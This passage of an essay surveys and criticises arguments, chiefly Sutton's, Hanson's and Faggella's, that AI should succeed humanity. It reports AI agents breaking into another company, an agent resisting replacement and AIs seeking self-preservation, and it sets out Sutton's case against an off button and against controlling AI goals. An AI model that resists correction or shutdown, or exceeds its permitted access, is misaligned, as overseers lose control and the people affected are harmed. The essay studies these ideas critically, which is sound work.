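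Page's view is easier to defend if he meant only that conscious machines would be worth having in the universe for their own sake. Musk has moved closer to that view. He told Patel that it would be good for intelligence to continue into the future, "ideally" including human intelligence, and that robots would do most of the colonising of the galaxy. He plainly wants people to survive, but "ideally" implies that he hopes for their survival and no longer treats it as a condition of a good future.

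## Richard Sutton's talks on succession to AI

The public knows Larry Page's opinion of machine successors only through other people, mainly Musk and Tegmark. Richard Sutton has defended a similar opinion himself in lectures and interviews since 2023, so his reasons are much easier to identify and evaluate.

Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his work on reinforcement learning. In this method, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and learns which actions bring more reward. One of his inventions, temporal difference learning, lets a program learn before it knows the outcome. A chess program, for example, keeps predicting whether it will win. If the prediction rises when it takes a piece, it learns from that rise to make such moves again. Sutton therefore thinks of an intelligent machine as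 something that has a goal and learns from its own experience how to reach it. This view shapes his forecast and affects how much his machines would inherit from people.

### The talks

In September 2022 Sutton posted on Twitter that within his readers' lifetimes AI researchers would understand intelligence well enough to "create beings of far greater intelligence than current humans" (quoted in Romero 2023). The next year he began to say that such beings would take over. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he told a conference in Toronto that AI systems were possible "successors" and proposed that people celebrate their achievements instead of resisting their rise.

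Sutton also spoke at the 2023 World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to a post on the cryptocurrency site Binance, he said that nobody can stop the change and that people should plan the transfer of power. The post is unreliable on details, since it confuses this plan with the Alberta Plan, a research programme on learning machines. In the talk, Sutton quoted Moravec's advice that humans should bow out when they can no longer contribute.

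Sutton's fullest statement is his September 2025 interview with Patel, *Richard Sutton*. There he calls intelligent machines "our offspring" but never "mind children", and he mentions Moravec only for "Moravec's paradox", the observation that reasoning is easier for computers than seeing and moving. He had made some of the same points that spring in a talk, *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design*, at the Upper Bound conference in Edmonton. He told the audience that he spent his days programming and that philosophy was only a hobby.

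Sutton returned to the subject at UCLA on 10 February 2026. In the abstract of that talk, *The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026), he calls AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe". Three months later he spoke at MIT about how to build AI, and the student newspaper's report of that talk doesn't mention succession.

### The four-part argument

Sutton told Patel that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable", and gave four premises:

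1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, and will go on to build superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Sutton considers all four premises "clear and sure to happen". The conclusion depends on every one of them, so modest doubts about each add up. If each premise were 90 per cent likely and independent of the others, the chance that all four are true would be about 66 per cent.

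Sutton's conclusion is also broad. Its "augmented humans" include the people who merge with machines in Kurzweil's forecast, so Sutton would be right even if everyone alive today enlarged their brains and no separate machine ever took over. He also sets no date, so succession in twenty years or in a thousand would fit his argument, although only the first would happen to people now alive.

### Can anyone stop it?

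The first premise is true as Sutton states it, and the events of 2026 support it. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for AI companies to coordinate the speed of development and for governments to cooperate. Altman agreed, and the Associated Press then reported a further pause at OpenAI. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry had no need to slow down, and President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The safety accord that six companies signed at the White House that month is voluntary.

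So nobody was in charge, and each pause was one company's decision, which that company could reverse. But the argument also depends on the claim that people can't hold back a particular technology without a world authority, and history doesn't support that claim. In 1987, governments that disagreed about much else agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Superintelligence would be a harder case, because those chemicals had substitutes and nobody expected them to help win a war. Sutton may well be right that governments won't agree to stop it, but the lack of a world authority shows only that stopping would be hard, as Kurzweil's reasons did. The pauses also show that a company can stop some work when it is frightened enough, even with rivals close behind.

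The second premise is probably true if "eventually" allows enough time. Sutton has been fairly cautious about dates. He put the chance of something like human-level AI at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear*. Romero, responding to the 2022 post, would bet on cognitive scientists to explain intelligence, but the argument doesn't depend on who explains it. The forecast may not need an explanation at all, since engineers could build superintelligence as they built today's language models, without understanding most of what happens inside. Succession would then come sooner, and people would understand much less about the machines succeeding them.

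Sutton's third premise is partly about what people will choose. Aguirre (2025), a physicist who campaigns against building superhuman AI, argues that the companies racing to build it can't win, because no organisation can be trusted to control systems that it can't predict or understand. If he is right, even a company that cares only about its own power has a reason to stop, since it will soon lose control of the machine it builds. The companies may not believe this until it is too late, but Sutton gives no reason to think they could never be persuaded. His claim that nobody will stop also makes it slightly less likely that anyone will try.

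### Does intelligence bring power?

Sutton relies mainly on his last premise to move from predicting technology to predicting who will rule. Among people, intelligence and power are only loosely linked. The most intelligent person in a country is hardly ever its president, and many excellent mathematicians struggle to pay the rent.

The gap in cleverness between humans and other animals is much wider, and humans have certainly come out on top, but cleverness may not be the main reason. During an argument about how children learn, Patel described the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on seal hunting in the Arctic. No one could reason out all the steps, from making the bait to preparing the meat so that it isn't poisonous. Each generation copied its elders and made small changes, and the skill built up over a very long time. If Henrich is right, people owe much of their power to accumulated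 culture, and a single brilliant machine might be about as helpless as a brilliant person stranded alone.

This gives people little comfort, however, because machines may accumulate knowledge far better than we do. Sutton points out that every child has to learn about the world from scratch, whereas engineers could copy what one machine has learned into the next. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, makes a similar point in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*. He adds that AI systems will come to seek power and self-preservation as means to their other goals, and he puts the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within twenty years at 20 per cent.

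Machines could also gain power without seeking it. David Duvenaud, an AI safety researcher at the University of Toronto, warns that AI could quietly outcompete people throughout society, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?*. If a company does well after replacing its managers with better machines, its competitors may have to do the same. People could end up with nothing important to decide, even if no machine rebels. Duvenaud's forecast is close to Sutton's, but he sees it as a danger to avert.

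This premise has a gap, because intelligence can bring power to someone other than its possessor, as when a good investment manager makes her clients rich. Sutton holds that nothing counts as intelligent unless it has a goal, but he also told Patel that the reward a machine works for is "arbitrary". A chess program's reward could be winning, just as a squirrel's could be nuts. A machine's reward could also be its owner's satisfaction, in which case the owner would get whatever the machine gained. Nobody yet knows how to give a superintelligent machine such a goal reliably. If engineers learned how, machines could become the most intelligent things on Earth and still work for their human owners.

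### From replication to design

None of this makes succession good, and Sutton says that it could turn out well or badly. He has separate reasons for welcoming it.

One of Sutton's arguments is that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, so building intelligence would be a great success for science and the humanities. In the University of Alberta's *Unexpected insights from an AI rock star*, he calls the work "the natural continuation of what humans are". This is a good reason to be proud of the discovery, but people can be proud of it without wanting AI to succeed them, just as a biologist can be proud of working out how a virus spreads and still want it to stay in the laboratory.

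Sutton's other reason depends on people stepping back from being human and taking "the point of view of the universe". He sees four great stages in its history: dust gathered into stars, stars made planets, life appeared on planets, and living things are now producing designed beings. Plants, animals and people are replicators, meaning they can copy themselves without understanding how they work. Parents, for example, produce intelligent children with no idea how intelligence works. A designer who understands intelligence can change it deliberately and much faster. Sutton expects AIs to design other AIs until design and construction have replaced replication altogether. He thinks people should be proud to have started this.

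In Moravec's genetic takeover, inheritance continues and only its carrier changes, whereas Sutton thinks inheritance by copying will end. Sutton then calls the machines offspring, which is odd because he has just explained that they will not come into being the way offspring do.

The machines Sutton describes elsewhere don't fit the age of design very well either. If one machine learns about the world and engineers copy its knowledge into thousands of others, that is replication, and far more exact than anything in biology. In The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he also imagines a core program of about five pages and a mind that contains "nothing specific to the world" until it learns. Its designers might understand the five pages perfectly, but they wouldn't understand most of the knowledge, habits and plans that grew out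 of them.

A new stage isn't necessarily a better one, since a star swelling up and swallowing its planets is also a new stage. Sutton's history of the universe shows that designed minds would be new and important, which few people doubt. To judge whether they would be worth having, he would need to leave the point of view of the universe and consider what their lives were like and what they did to everyone else.

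### How much they would inherit

If machines descend from us by inheriting our culture, today's language models are the best candidates so far, but Sutton thinks they are the wrong starting point for superintelligence.

He objects that a language model learns what a person would say rather than what would happen. He thinks that it has no real goal, because predicting the next word doesn't change anything in the world, and that it doesn't learn from surprises after its training. He wants machines that act, see the results and keep learning for as long as they run. In *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay, he argued that methods that build in human knowledge do well at first but eventually lose to methods that rely on more computation. One of his examples is the game-playing program AlphaZero, which surpassed its predecessor AlphaGo by learning only from its own play, without the human knowledge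 AlphaGo had used.

Patel objected that the two kinds of learning could be combined, with a language model supplying sensible first guesses for a machine that then learned from experience. Systems trained partly in this way had already reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Sutton replied that proving theorems is more like planning than learning about the physical world. He accepted that starting from human knowledge needn't be bad in principle, but said it always had been in practice, because researchers get locked into it.

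Sutton may be right about the next breakthrough, but he has yet to demonstrate it. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he has founded a company, Oak Lab, with a former student to build agents that keep learning, and he thinks language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. At MIT he described a design called OaK, in which an agent sets problems for itself, like a baby trying to make a toy sound again. He admitted that he couldn't show large examples, because neural networks still tend to forget old things when they learn new ones.

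If Sutton succeeds, his machines will have a weaker claim to be humanity's children than the language models he wants to replace. He told Patel that understanding a squirrel would get us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, and that language is "a small veneer on the surface". But Moravec thought that veneer was the part worth handing on. A machine that taught itself about the world from nothing, and then copied that knowledge to others, might inherit from people only a learning method that squirrels also have.

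A machine would learn more from people if it grew up among them. Sutton says the world is too big for anyone to teach a machine everything beforehand, so a machine at work would have to find out what its colleagues were like. It might also pick up jokes, manners and a sense of fairness, as an immigrant does, but a machine that spent its early life mining an asteroid would not. Whether the AI successors Sutton describes were our cultural descendants would therefore depend on where they lived and with whom, and he mentions neither in his case for being proud of them.

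### Choosing to be proud

Sutton told Patel that it is up to us whether we call the machines our offspring and celebrate what they achieve, or decide that "they're not us" and feel horrified. He doesn't claim to prove that they would be our children, and he admits to being puzzled about how such feelings could be a choice when people hold them so strongly.

Deciding to feel pride in a machine that one has never met, and that may have no interest in people, is more like deciding to be proud of a stranger who shares one's surname than like adopting a child. Adoption also rests on a choice, and an adopted son is as much the couple's own as any other child would be, but they bring him up, and he comes to love them or at least to know them.

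Patel raised a different objection, that even if the machines belong to the family, this is no reason to feel comfortable about them. The Nazis were human, he said, and anyone who learned that the next generation would be Nazis would be very worried about handing them power. This seems right, and it seriously weakens Sutton's argument, because it applies however close the relationship is.

The first of Sutton's two replies was that most people have no say in who controls nuclear weapons or governments anyway. His earlier appearance on Daniel Faggella's interview series was titled "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place", which is a stronger claim. An ordinary voter does have very little influence, but she is partly protected because her rulers need people like her to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Rulers who had machines for all of this would be much freer to ignore her, so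 having little control now is a reason to worry about losing the rest.

His second reply was that people's attitudes to AI depend on their attitudes to change, and that he is open to change because he thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad". Patel answered that a Russian fed up with the tsar should still have asked what kind of change was on offer before supporting the Bolsheviks. Sutton didn't really dispute this, and agreed that people should try to make the future good, but he warned them against feeling entitled to always have things their way because humans were here first. He recommended working on nearer goals, such as one's family, since he thought it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the whole future go one way.

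There is some sense in that, because people who were certain how history ought to go have done terrible things. But someone who doesn't want machines to take over isn't trying to arrange the whole future. She may only want her grandchildren to have a place in it, which is the sort of family goal Sutton approves of. Researchers who build superintelligence would also do more to determine the future than anyone who asked them to wait.

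Near the end of the conversation, Sutton said that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people" and called this very important. This is hard to reconcile with everything else he says. If succession is inevitable, it will also happen to people who refuse it. A rule against imposing it would give people something close to a veto, and if Sutton took such a rule seriously, he would have to support at least some of the restraints he opposes.

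### Decentralised cooperation

Sutton opposes most of these restraints because he thinks they resemble governments' control of people. BetaKit reports that at Upper Bound he compared tariffs, economic sanctions and calls to control speech with letters asking for a pause in AI, limits on computing power, and attempts to align AI with human goals. He found the arguments for the two sorts of control "eerily similar" and thought fear lay behind both. That September he told a conference in Shanghai that certain organisations and people stoke fear of AI because they benefit from it, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). Some surely do, but others benefit when people feel confident about AI, so their motives don't help to settle how dangerous it is.

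Sutton recommends "decentralized cooperation" rather than central control. Under this arrangement, people or machines with different goals deal with each other because they all gain. Markets and much of science work this way. He admitted to his audience in Edmonton that humans are often bad at it.

Sutton's list of threats groups together things that have little in common. A government can force an editor to stop publishing by banning a newspaper, but companies are free to ignore a letter asking them to pause. If rival companies slowed down together because each felt safer that way, they would be cooperating without central control, as Sutton recommends. Amodei's proposal that the industry coordinate its pace is much closer to this kind of cooperation than to a tariff.

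Sutton has better grounds for fearing that one government or company might control all the powerful AI, since it could then do as it liked with everyone else. Spreading the machines among many owners is also dangerous, because each owner would be under pressure to let them act freely before the others did. Zvi Mowshowitz discusses this choice in an interview called *Pick Your Poison*, along with the need to pace development and why he thinks modest caution may not be enough.

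Cooperation, like the good reputation Moravec relied on, mainly protects those who have something to offer. Farmers fed and housed horses for centuries because they needed them to pull ploughs. When tractors did the work more cheaply, the number of working horses collapsed, although nobody was hostile to them. Sutton's fourth premise is that machines will end up with most of the resources and power. If so, people would lose the conditions that make cooperation safe for them just as they came to depend on it.

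### Citizens, children and the off button

In Toronto, Sutton had argued more specifically against fixing AI's goals. He thought it arrogant to assume that human goals are best, and asked who had the authority to choose them. He said that people with different aims manage to live together, so machines might too. He accepted that a self-driving car should do as it is told, but suggested treating some AI systems more like citizens than tools. He also said it would be wrong to keep powerful ones as slaves.

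If a machine can suffer or has plans of its own, he is probably right about slavery. But the comparison with free people overlooks how a machine gets its goals. Someone has to decide what a learning machine will find rewarding, or leave it to accident, whereas nobody chooses a person's wishes before birth. Designers can't avoid that choice by being modest. Citizenship would also need a good deal of adjustment, because with one vote per citizen, a program that could copy itself a million times before an election would have a million votes.

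Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, agreed with much of this at the Toronto session, including the difficulty of deciding who sets AI's values. He objected to thinking about intelligence in terms of dominance, and said that history contains almost no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Sutton agreed and said that he wanted to avoid dominance. The historical claim is hard to accept, since people hunted the great auk and Steller's sea cow to extinction, though for feathers and meat rather than out of a wish to dominate. Rifat's account of the discussion, which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield chaired, also lists as a point of agreement that history has unexpected downturns, so culture and individual decisions can make a difference. This fits poorly with the idea that succession is inevitable.

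Sutton relies on parenthood most directly in an essay by David A. Price for the Wall Street Journal, long extracts of which appear in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. He told Price that AIs differ from other inventions because they are like children, and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn a child off for doing the wrong thing. No parent would, but turning off a child would kill her, while an engineer can stop a program, look for the fault and restart it with its memory intact. Parents also control small children in many ways, and the police and courts take over part of that job when the children grow up, but there might be no one to do it for a superintelligent machine.

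Hinton instead compares today's AI to a cute tiger cub, which is harmless now but may not be when it grows up. Even someone who raised a cub with great affection would be foolish to trust the grown tiger as she would trust her grown daughter, because the daughter was born with a nature much like hers and the tiger wasn't. Sutton's comparison of AI to children assumes that a machine would be more like the daughter, but his wish to build minds that owe little to human knowledge makes this harder to believe.

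Patel used the comparison with children against Sutton too. Good parents don't plan their son's career, he said, but they do try to give him sound values, so that he will behave decently if he ever becomes powerful. Sutton asked whether there were any values that everybody could agree on. Patel thought not, but said that this doesn't stop parents from teaching their children to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton accepted that we teach children general principles, but said that they will still come up with values that seem strange to their parents. Children do, and most parents can tolerate this because those values seldom involve getting rid of the parents.

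Price asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton said that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA", that most species go extinct, and that humans might one day no longer be the most interesting part of the universe. If humans really were "holding the universe back", he thought their extinction would be OK.

Quoting only the last few words is unfair to Sutton because it leaves out his condition. But the condition is strange, since those who object to extinction are mostly thinking of people's lives, and few of them have any special feeling for DNA. Being less interesting than a machine also doesn't make a person replaceable. In *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Frank Landymore notes another problem: people who see humanity as a stepping stone treat it as expendable while also giving it an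 essential part in the story of the cosmos. He asks why the cosmos should require this. Sutton said at Upper Bound that part of our role in the universe is to create intelligent machines. He could drop the idea of a role and claim only that the result would be better, but he would then have to explain what "better" means in a universe without people.

It is also unclear whether people would be the ones holding the universe back. A commenter on the LessWrong post *a case against successionism for galaxy brain gavin* points to experiments by Anthropic in which an AI agent resisted replacement even by a more capable model with the same goals. Once in power, such an AI might never allow anyone to build something better. Sutton worries about a related risk to the AIs themselves. He told Patel that an AI might send out a copy of itself to study a subject such as Indonesia, then want to absorb what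 the copy had learned. He warned that the copy could return with hidden goals and destroy the original, so the AI would need to be very careful before letting it back in. People might reasonably be just as careful with the AIs they create.

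## Robin Hanson, Daniel Faggella and the return of the idea in the 2020s

Sutton told Patel that people can choose whether to call intelligent machines their offspring. The economist Robin Hanson, who worked in AI research from 1984 to 1993, thinks they will be our offspring whatever we call them. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, a 2023 essay for the online magazine Quillette, he writes that future human-level AIs are "literally our descendants". He takes the term "mind children" from Moravec and Minsky, and uses it to answer people who want to stop AI research because they think AI will kill everyone.

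Hanson's earlier book *The Age of Em* (2016) imagines a simpler case, an economy run by "ems", his name for uploaded people. An em would remember growing up as a human, so few people would deny that it came from humanity. The AIs in the 2023 essay were not uploaded from people, so Hanson needs an argument to connect them to us.

### Strangers or descendants

Hanson thinks that evolution made people afraid of strange and powerful rivals, and that recent advances in AI have set off this fear. People now compare AI to an invasion by hostile aliens. He replies that AIs will be humanity's descendants, not competing aliens, and that natural selection favours creatures that help their descendants, even very different ones. He says it would be "a huge evolutionary mistake" to fight one's descendants because they seem strange.

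Hanson argues that AIs are our descendants by defining "genes" broadly, as whatever in a person shapes their behaviour and that of their descendants. These genes were mostly in DNA for billions of years, but he thinks that in humans they have been mostly in culture for at least ten thousand years. Engineers are now giving AIs a taste for laughter, friendship, music, law and liberty, because people want machines they can share a world with. Hanson expects those AIs to pass these tastes on when they help build better ones.

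This improves on Moravec's account, in which machines mainly inherited knowledge and it was unclear why they would keep it. An AI that valued friendship would have a reason to want its successors to value it too. But engineers give AIs such tastes to suit people, and there would be less reason to do so once AIs dealt mostly with each other. Engineers may also have given the AI only a habit of talking warmly about friendship, which its successors could drop without missing anything.

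Hanson's appeal to natural selection is less convincing. In *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a blogger who writes about cultural evolution accuses him of failing to distinguish ordinary genes from culture, which are indeed passed on in very different ways. Selection among ordinary genes favours helping those who carry copies of one's DNA, and an AI carries none, even if it shares our tastes. If culture counts instead, a teacher's pupils are her descendants in the same sense as Hanson's AIs are ours. That connection is real, but few teachers treat their pupils as heirs. People also don't have to want what natural selection favours. By its standard, using contraception is a mistake too, but most couples who use it aren't troubled by that.

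Hanson adds an analogy with space travel, in which someone wants to ban people from leaving the Earth because settlers in space would eventually outnumber those at home and might kill them. Hanson thinks this reasoning is confused, since there are no space people yet and both groups would be our descendants. He is right that nobody today has a reason to favour one set of unborn people over the other. But if the settlers seemed likely to bomb the Earth within thirty years, people living here would worry about themselves and their children, and that worry need not involve any prejudice against life in space.

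### What ordinary generations share

Part of Hanson's case rests on a comparison with our biological descendants and doesn't depend on evolution. They will also differ from us, perhaps enormously. A devout farmer's wife from 1500 would be shocked by much of what her descendants now believe, yet hardly anyone thinks she should have been able to prevent it. If different values are a reason to keep AIs under permanent control, they seem to be a reason to control future people as well.

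The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines Hanson's charge in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* To "other" someone is to treat them as alien and therefore as a threat. Carlsmith takes the charge seriously because people have learned to be wary of anyone who seeks control over everything, and some people who fear AI would need a lot of control to feel safe.

However, ordinary generations share things that people and AIs may not. The farmer's wife and her descendants have nearly the same bodies, so they feel hunger, pain and grief similarly. Each generation also brought up the next and lived beside it for decades, so values changed while the old could still argue and the young still needed them. An AI might learn from the same books as people but have no such body or childhood, and its values could change in an afternoon.

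*Why I am not a successionist* contrasts human evolution from apes with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat. The llamas become very clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees, and take over the planet. The llamas may well be better than the chimpanzees, but the chimpanzees have no descendants. Hanson could answer that these llamas learned nothing from the chimpanzees, whereas AIs learn a great deal from people. That makes AIs more like descendants than the llamas are, but less so than grandchildren, and still far from "literally our descendants".

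Hanson also describes the choice as one between present and future generations. But today's children and their descendants are part of the future too. Parents who would gladly make way for their daughter may refuse to make way for a machine that competes with her.

In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), Hanson considers a mild revolution in which AIs seize ownership of themselves but leave other property alone. AIs would be easy to multiply, so they would compete with each other until their wages barely covered the cost of running them. Their former owners would therefore lose very little, and people could do well from their other assets. This is sensible economics if the AIs seize nothing else. It offers much less to people who live on their wages, because they would have to compete with the AIs for work and may have no other assets.

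### Faggella's worthy successor

Hanson's argument covers any AI that takes up human culture, whether it turns out well or badly. Daniel Faggella, who founded the market research company Emerj and hosts the podcast The Trajectory, is much more selective. He thinks the aim of building human-level AI should be to create a "worthy successor". *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*, a Truthdig essay by the philosopher Émile Torres, quotes Faggella's definition of this as an intelligence "so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly prefer" that it, and not humanity, run the government and decide the future of life.

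Long before Faggella, Moravec predicted in the abstract of his May 1994 talk that once robots could reason like humans, humanity would have "produced a worthy successor" or, from another point of view, transformed itself. Moravec used "worthy" to praise machines he expected anyway. Faggella had made it a test for machines to pass by May 2024, when he discussed what a worthy successor is in *Dan Faggella on the Race to AGI* (2024), an episode of the Future of Life Institute's podcast.

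To pass the test, a machine must exceed all of humanity in capability, intelligence, ability to survive and moral value. A ruthless conqueror could meet the first three criteria, so the test depends almost entirely on moral value. Faggella closely links moral value to consciousness, and has written that "whatever carries the most sentience SHOULD be the one running the show".

His endorsement is therefore conditional. If Searle is right that computers can't feel anything, no computer would qualify, and Faggella would have no reason to welcome its rule. The astronomer Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, appears on Faggella's podcast in an episode whose title includes the same condition, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. In January 2026, Faggella and the journalist Robert Wright spent part of their conversation for *AI After Us* discussing kinds of succession to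 avoid.

But someone has to judge whether a machine meets the condition and, as Kurzweil admitted, no experiment could prove that it is conscious. The judges would also have to be right the first time, since a successor in control of the government could refuse to give it back. Faggella's definition also doesn't settle who "you" is, and so whose preference counts if he would gladly hand over to a certain machine and his neighbour would not.

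Consciousness is also an odd qualification for governing. A toddler may feel joy and misery more intensely than a mayor does, which is a reason to treat her kindly but not to give her the mayor's job. Faggella does require ability as well. Still, even if a being were both wiser and more sentient than people, it would deserve their respect, and perhaps their votes, but they would have no obligation to disappear.

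### The symposiums of 2025

Faggella held two gatherings on the subject in 2025. The first was in June, at a San Francisco mansion said to be worth $30 million. Tangermann, relying on a report in Wired, writes in *Top AI Researchers Meet to Discuss What Comes After Humanity* that speakers suggested AI might discover deeper values than any people know of. They also said that machines should learn to pursue "the good", and worried about enslaving something that could suffer. Faggella claimed that the big AI laboratories know their work is likely to end humanity but have strong incentives not to talk about it. He said his group was for "the slowing down of AI progress, if anything", to make sure it goes in the right direction.

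The journalist Sigal Samuel attended the second, held that September at the New York Academy of Sciences, and described it in her Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella told the audience that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He called humanity a torch carrying that flame and asked whether people should let AI take over if it could carry the flame much further. He said he didn't want to tie all moral hopes forever to "23 chromosomes", and the audience applauded loudly.

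The torch is a poor comparison for people, who are themselves conscious. A runner can pass the flame to a new torch and throw the old one away without harming anyone, because a torch feels nothing. If the flame is consciousness, each person is a separate flame, and lighting a bigger one elsewhere doesn't require putting anyone's out. Faggella's argument is a good one for adding conscious machines to the universe, if engineers can make them, but by itself it doesn't support replacing people with them.

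At drinks afterwards, a biologist told Samuel that AI should work out how best to merge with humans, and that people should then let it control its own evolution. He expected only a select group to make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company said he was okay "on the cosmic level" with no humans surviving. He thought the human spirit would live on through AIs because they have learned from human text.

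The researcher makes almost the same claim of descent as Moravec, but about language models instead of robots. This claim has the same weakness as Moravec's promise that machines would keep a record of us, because the people would still be gone.

Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, disagreed. He told the New York symposium that he wanted AI to remain a tool that helps humans flourish. Faggella called him brave and said this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him.

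### Effective accelerationism

Faggella's interest in slowing down separates him from effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", a movement for faster technological growth. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts under the name Beff Jezos, founded it in 2022. Like Faggella, Verdon doesn't mind whether future intelligence runs on cells or chips. He wrote that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

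Verdon's reasons come from physics. In notes on the movement's principles, he starts from Jeremy England's work on how matter can rearrange itself to draw energy from its surroundings. He concludes that futures in which matter captures more free energy, the kind that can do work, and turns it into entropy are far more likely. One of e/acc's goals is to speed up this process.

Even if the physics is right, it gives nobody a reason to help. People build railings even though gravity favours falling. Using up free energy is also a bad measure of something's worth, because a forest fire does it much faster than a forest. Verdon doesn't need to claim that machines are our children, since on his view physics would favour them anyway. Unlike Faggella, he doesn't ask in these notes for a successor to be conscious or good.

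Some well-known supporters of e/acc may not want succession. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", but he also wrote in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that people will "always be the masters of technology". Someone who believes that can want to build AI quickly without expecting it to take over from people.

### How far the idea has spread

By 2026 Moravec's phrase was back in the newspapers. Laura Spinney's *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (2026), published in the Guardian on 31 May, opens with a dinner party in Silicon Valley. The host told his guests, who all worked in AI, that it was amazing to be the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, and that people could now simply upload their minds.

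The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told a similar story in an interview that Torres quotes. At a lunch in Palo Alto, some young AI scientists said they would never have a "bio baby", because parents become committed to their human baby, and it is more important to be committed to the AI of the future. Lanier added that he often hears people in the field say it would be good to wipe out humanity.

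These stories are anecdotes. Spinney's comes from an unnamed researcher's paraphrase of an unnamed host, who may have been showing off to his guests. He was also talking about uploading, which would make heirs unnecessary. Samuel's account is better evidence because she attended the symposium, and she says that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI did too. But attending doesn't mean they agreed with its ideas, and people who accept an invitation to a symposium on worthy successors are hardly typical of their companies.

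None of these reports gives the share of AI researchers who would accept being replaced. A survey of how likely they think human extinction is wouldn't measure this, because a person can think a disaster likely and still dread it. De Garis's shows of hands had many faults, but he at least asked everybody in the room the same question. Samuel's statement that most people are "definitely not okay" with human extinction is very probably true, though she doesn't cite a poll.

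If Lanier's story is accurate, it also counts against Moravec, who hoped that people would come to feel about machines as they feel about their children. The scientists at the lunch thought that loving a child would make them less devoted to machines, so they proposed not having children. They were right that a parent loves a particular person, and that this love doesn't easily extend to the future of intelligence.

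### Torres on accepting extinction

Torres, the bluntest critic of these ideas, argues that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley accepts the forecast that machines will displace humans, and that a growing number also endorse that outcome, a position Torres calls "pro-extinctionist". Torres compares the outlook to religious beliefs about the end of the world, which have often influenced wars and governments, and considers it as serious a threat as nuclear war because its followers run companies that are trying to build superintelligence.

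A distinction from a 2023 Salon essay helps explain the charge. *Terminal extinction* happens when the last member of our species dies, while *final extinction* also requires that our species leave no successor. If genetic engineers produced a new species of ageless people with computers linked to their brains, and the remaining ordinary humans then died out, that would be terminal but not final extinction. An executive who promises to prevent "human extinction" might be thinking only of the final kind, and his listeners would be much less reassured if they knew.

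The distinction doesn't cover how the last humans die. They could grow old after choosing not to have children, or machines could kill them all in a single day. Many people who would be sad about the first outcome would fight to prevent the second.

Torres sometimes blurs such differences, for example by including Eliezer Yudkowsky, who campaigns for a worldwide halt to AI research. Yudkowsky said in an interview that he would sacrifice humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun, and Torres infers that he would apparently have no problem doing so. But Yudkowsky also said that people don't face this choice, and he has spent years trying to stop anyone from building such machines. His answer does support the narrower point that someone can oppose today's AI companies as fiercely as Torres does and still agree with Page or Sutton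 that a good enough successor would be worth the loss of humanity.

Torres is right to take the ideas seriously, since people who think an outcome is good will probably take fewer precautions against it. But Torres offers little evidence that the ideology causes the danger. A company might race to build the same machine just to make money, even if all its directors wanted humanity to survive.

### Kulveit on why builders come to believe it

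Jan Kulveit, a researcher on AI risk, asks why such ideas appeal to the people who build AI. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, he treats beliefs as memes, ideas that people copy from each other and alter. Some spread because they are useful, like the rule about stopping at red lights. Others spread because they relieve an uncomfortable conflict between a person's existing beliefs.

Kulveit thinks AI developers are under unusual strain of this kind. Most of them know the argument that machines much more powerful than people would be hard to control, yet they are helping to build such machines, and almost nobody wants to see themselves as a villain. They may also be sad that AI will outdo them at work they love, afraid of ending up on the wrong side of history, and used to thinking of technical progress as good. Believing that machines are humanity's rightful heirs relieves all this strain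 at once, because developers can then see themselves as heroes bringing about a good future and see nothing to mourn.

He thinks people can assemble this belief from older ideas, such as disgust at human cruelty, opposition to prejudice, and faith that history has a direction. Another is the idea that AIs are our children, for which he quotes Moravec and Sutton. He adds that AI systems may now spread such ideas themselves, because a chatbot that persuades its users that it deserves moral concern will keep their attention.

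Kulveit's explanation is plausible, but it can't show that the belief is false, as some readers pointed out in the comments on *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. One noted that a critic could explain fear of AI in the same way, by saying that people enjoy knowing a hugely important secret. The same reasoning would cast doubt on most beliefs, since most suit the people who hold them.

Kulveit answered that the case is special because the questions are so hard. In ethics and long-range forecasting, he argued, clever people can find deep-sounding reasons for almost any conclusion, so they tend to end up with one they wanted for other reasons. He also said that almost no philosophers endorse the kinds of succession he has in mind, and that those who examine the arguments find clear mistakes. That is a better reason for doubt, although it relies on his impression of what philosophers think, and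 on mistakes in the arguments rather than the psychology of the people who accept them.

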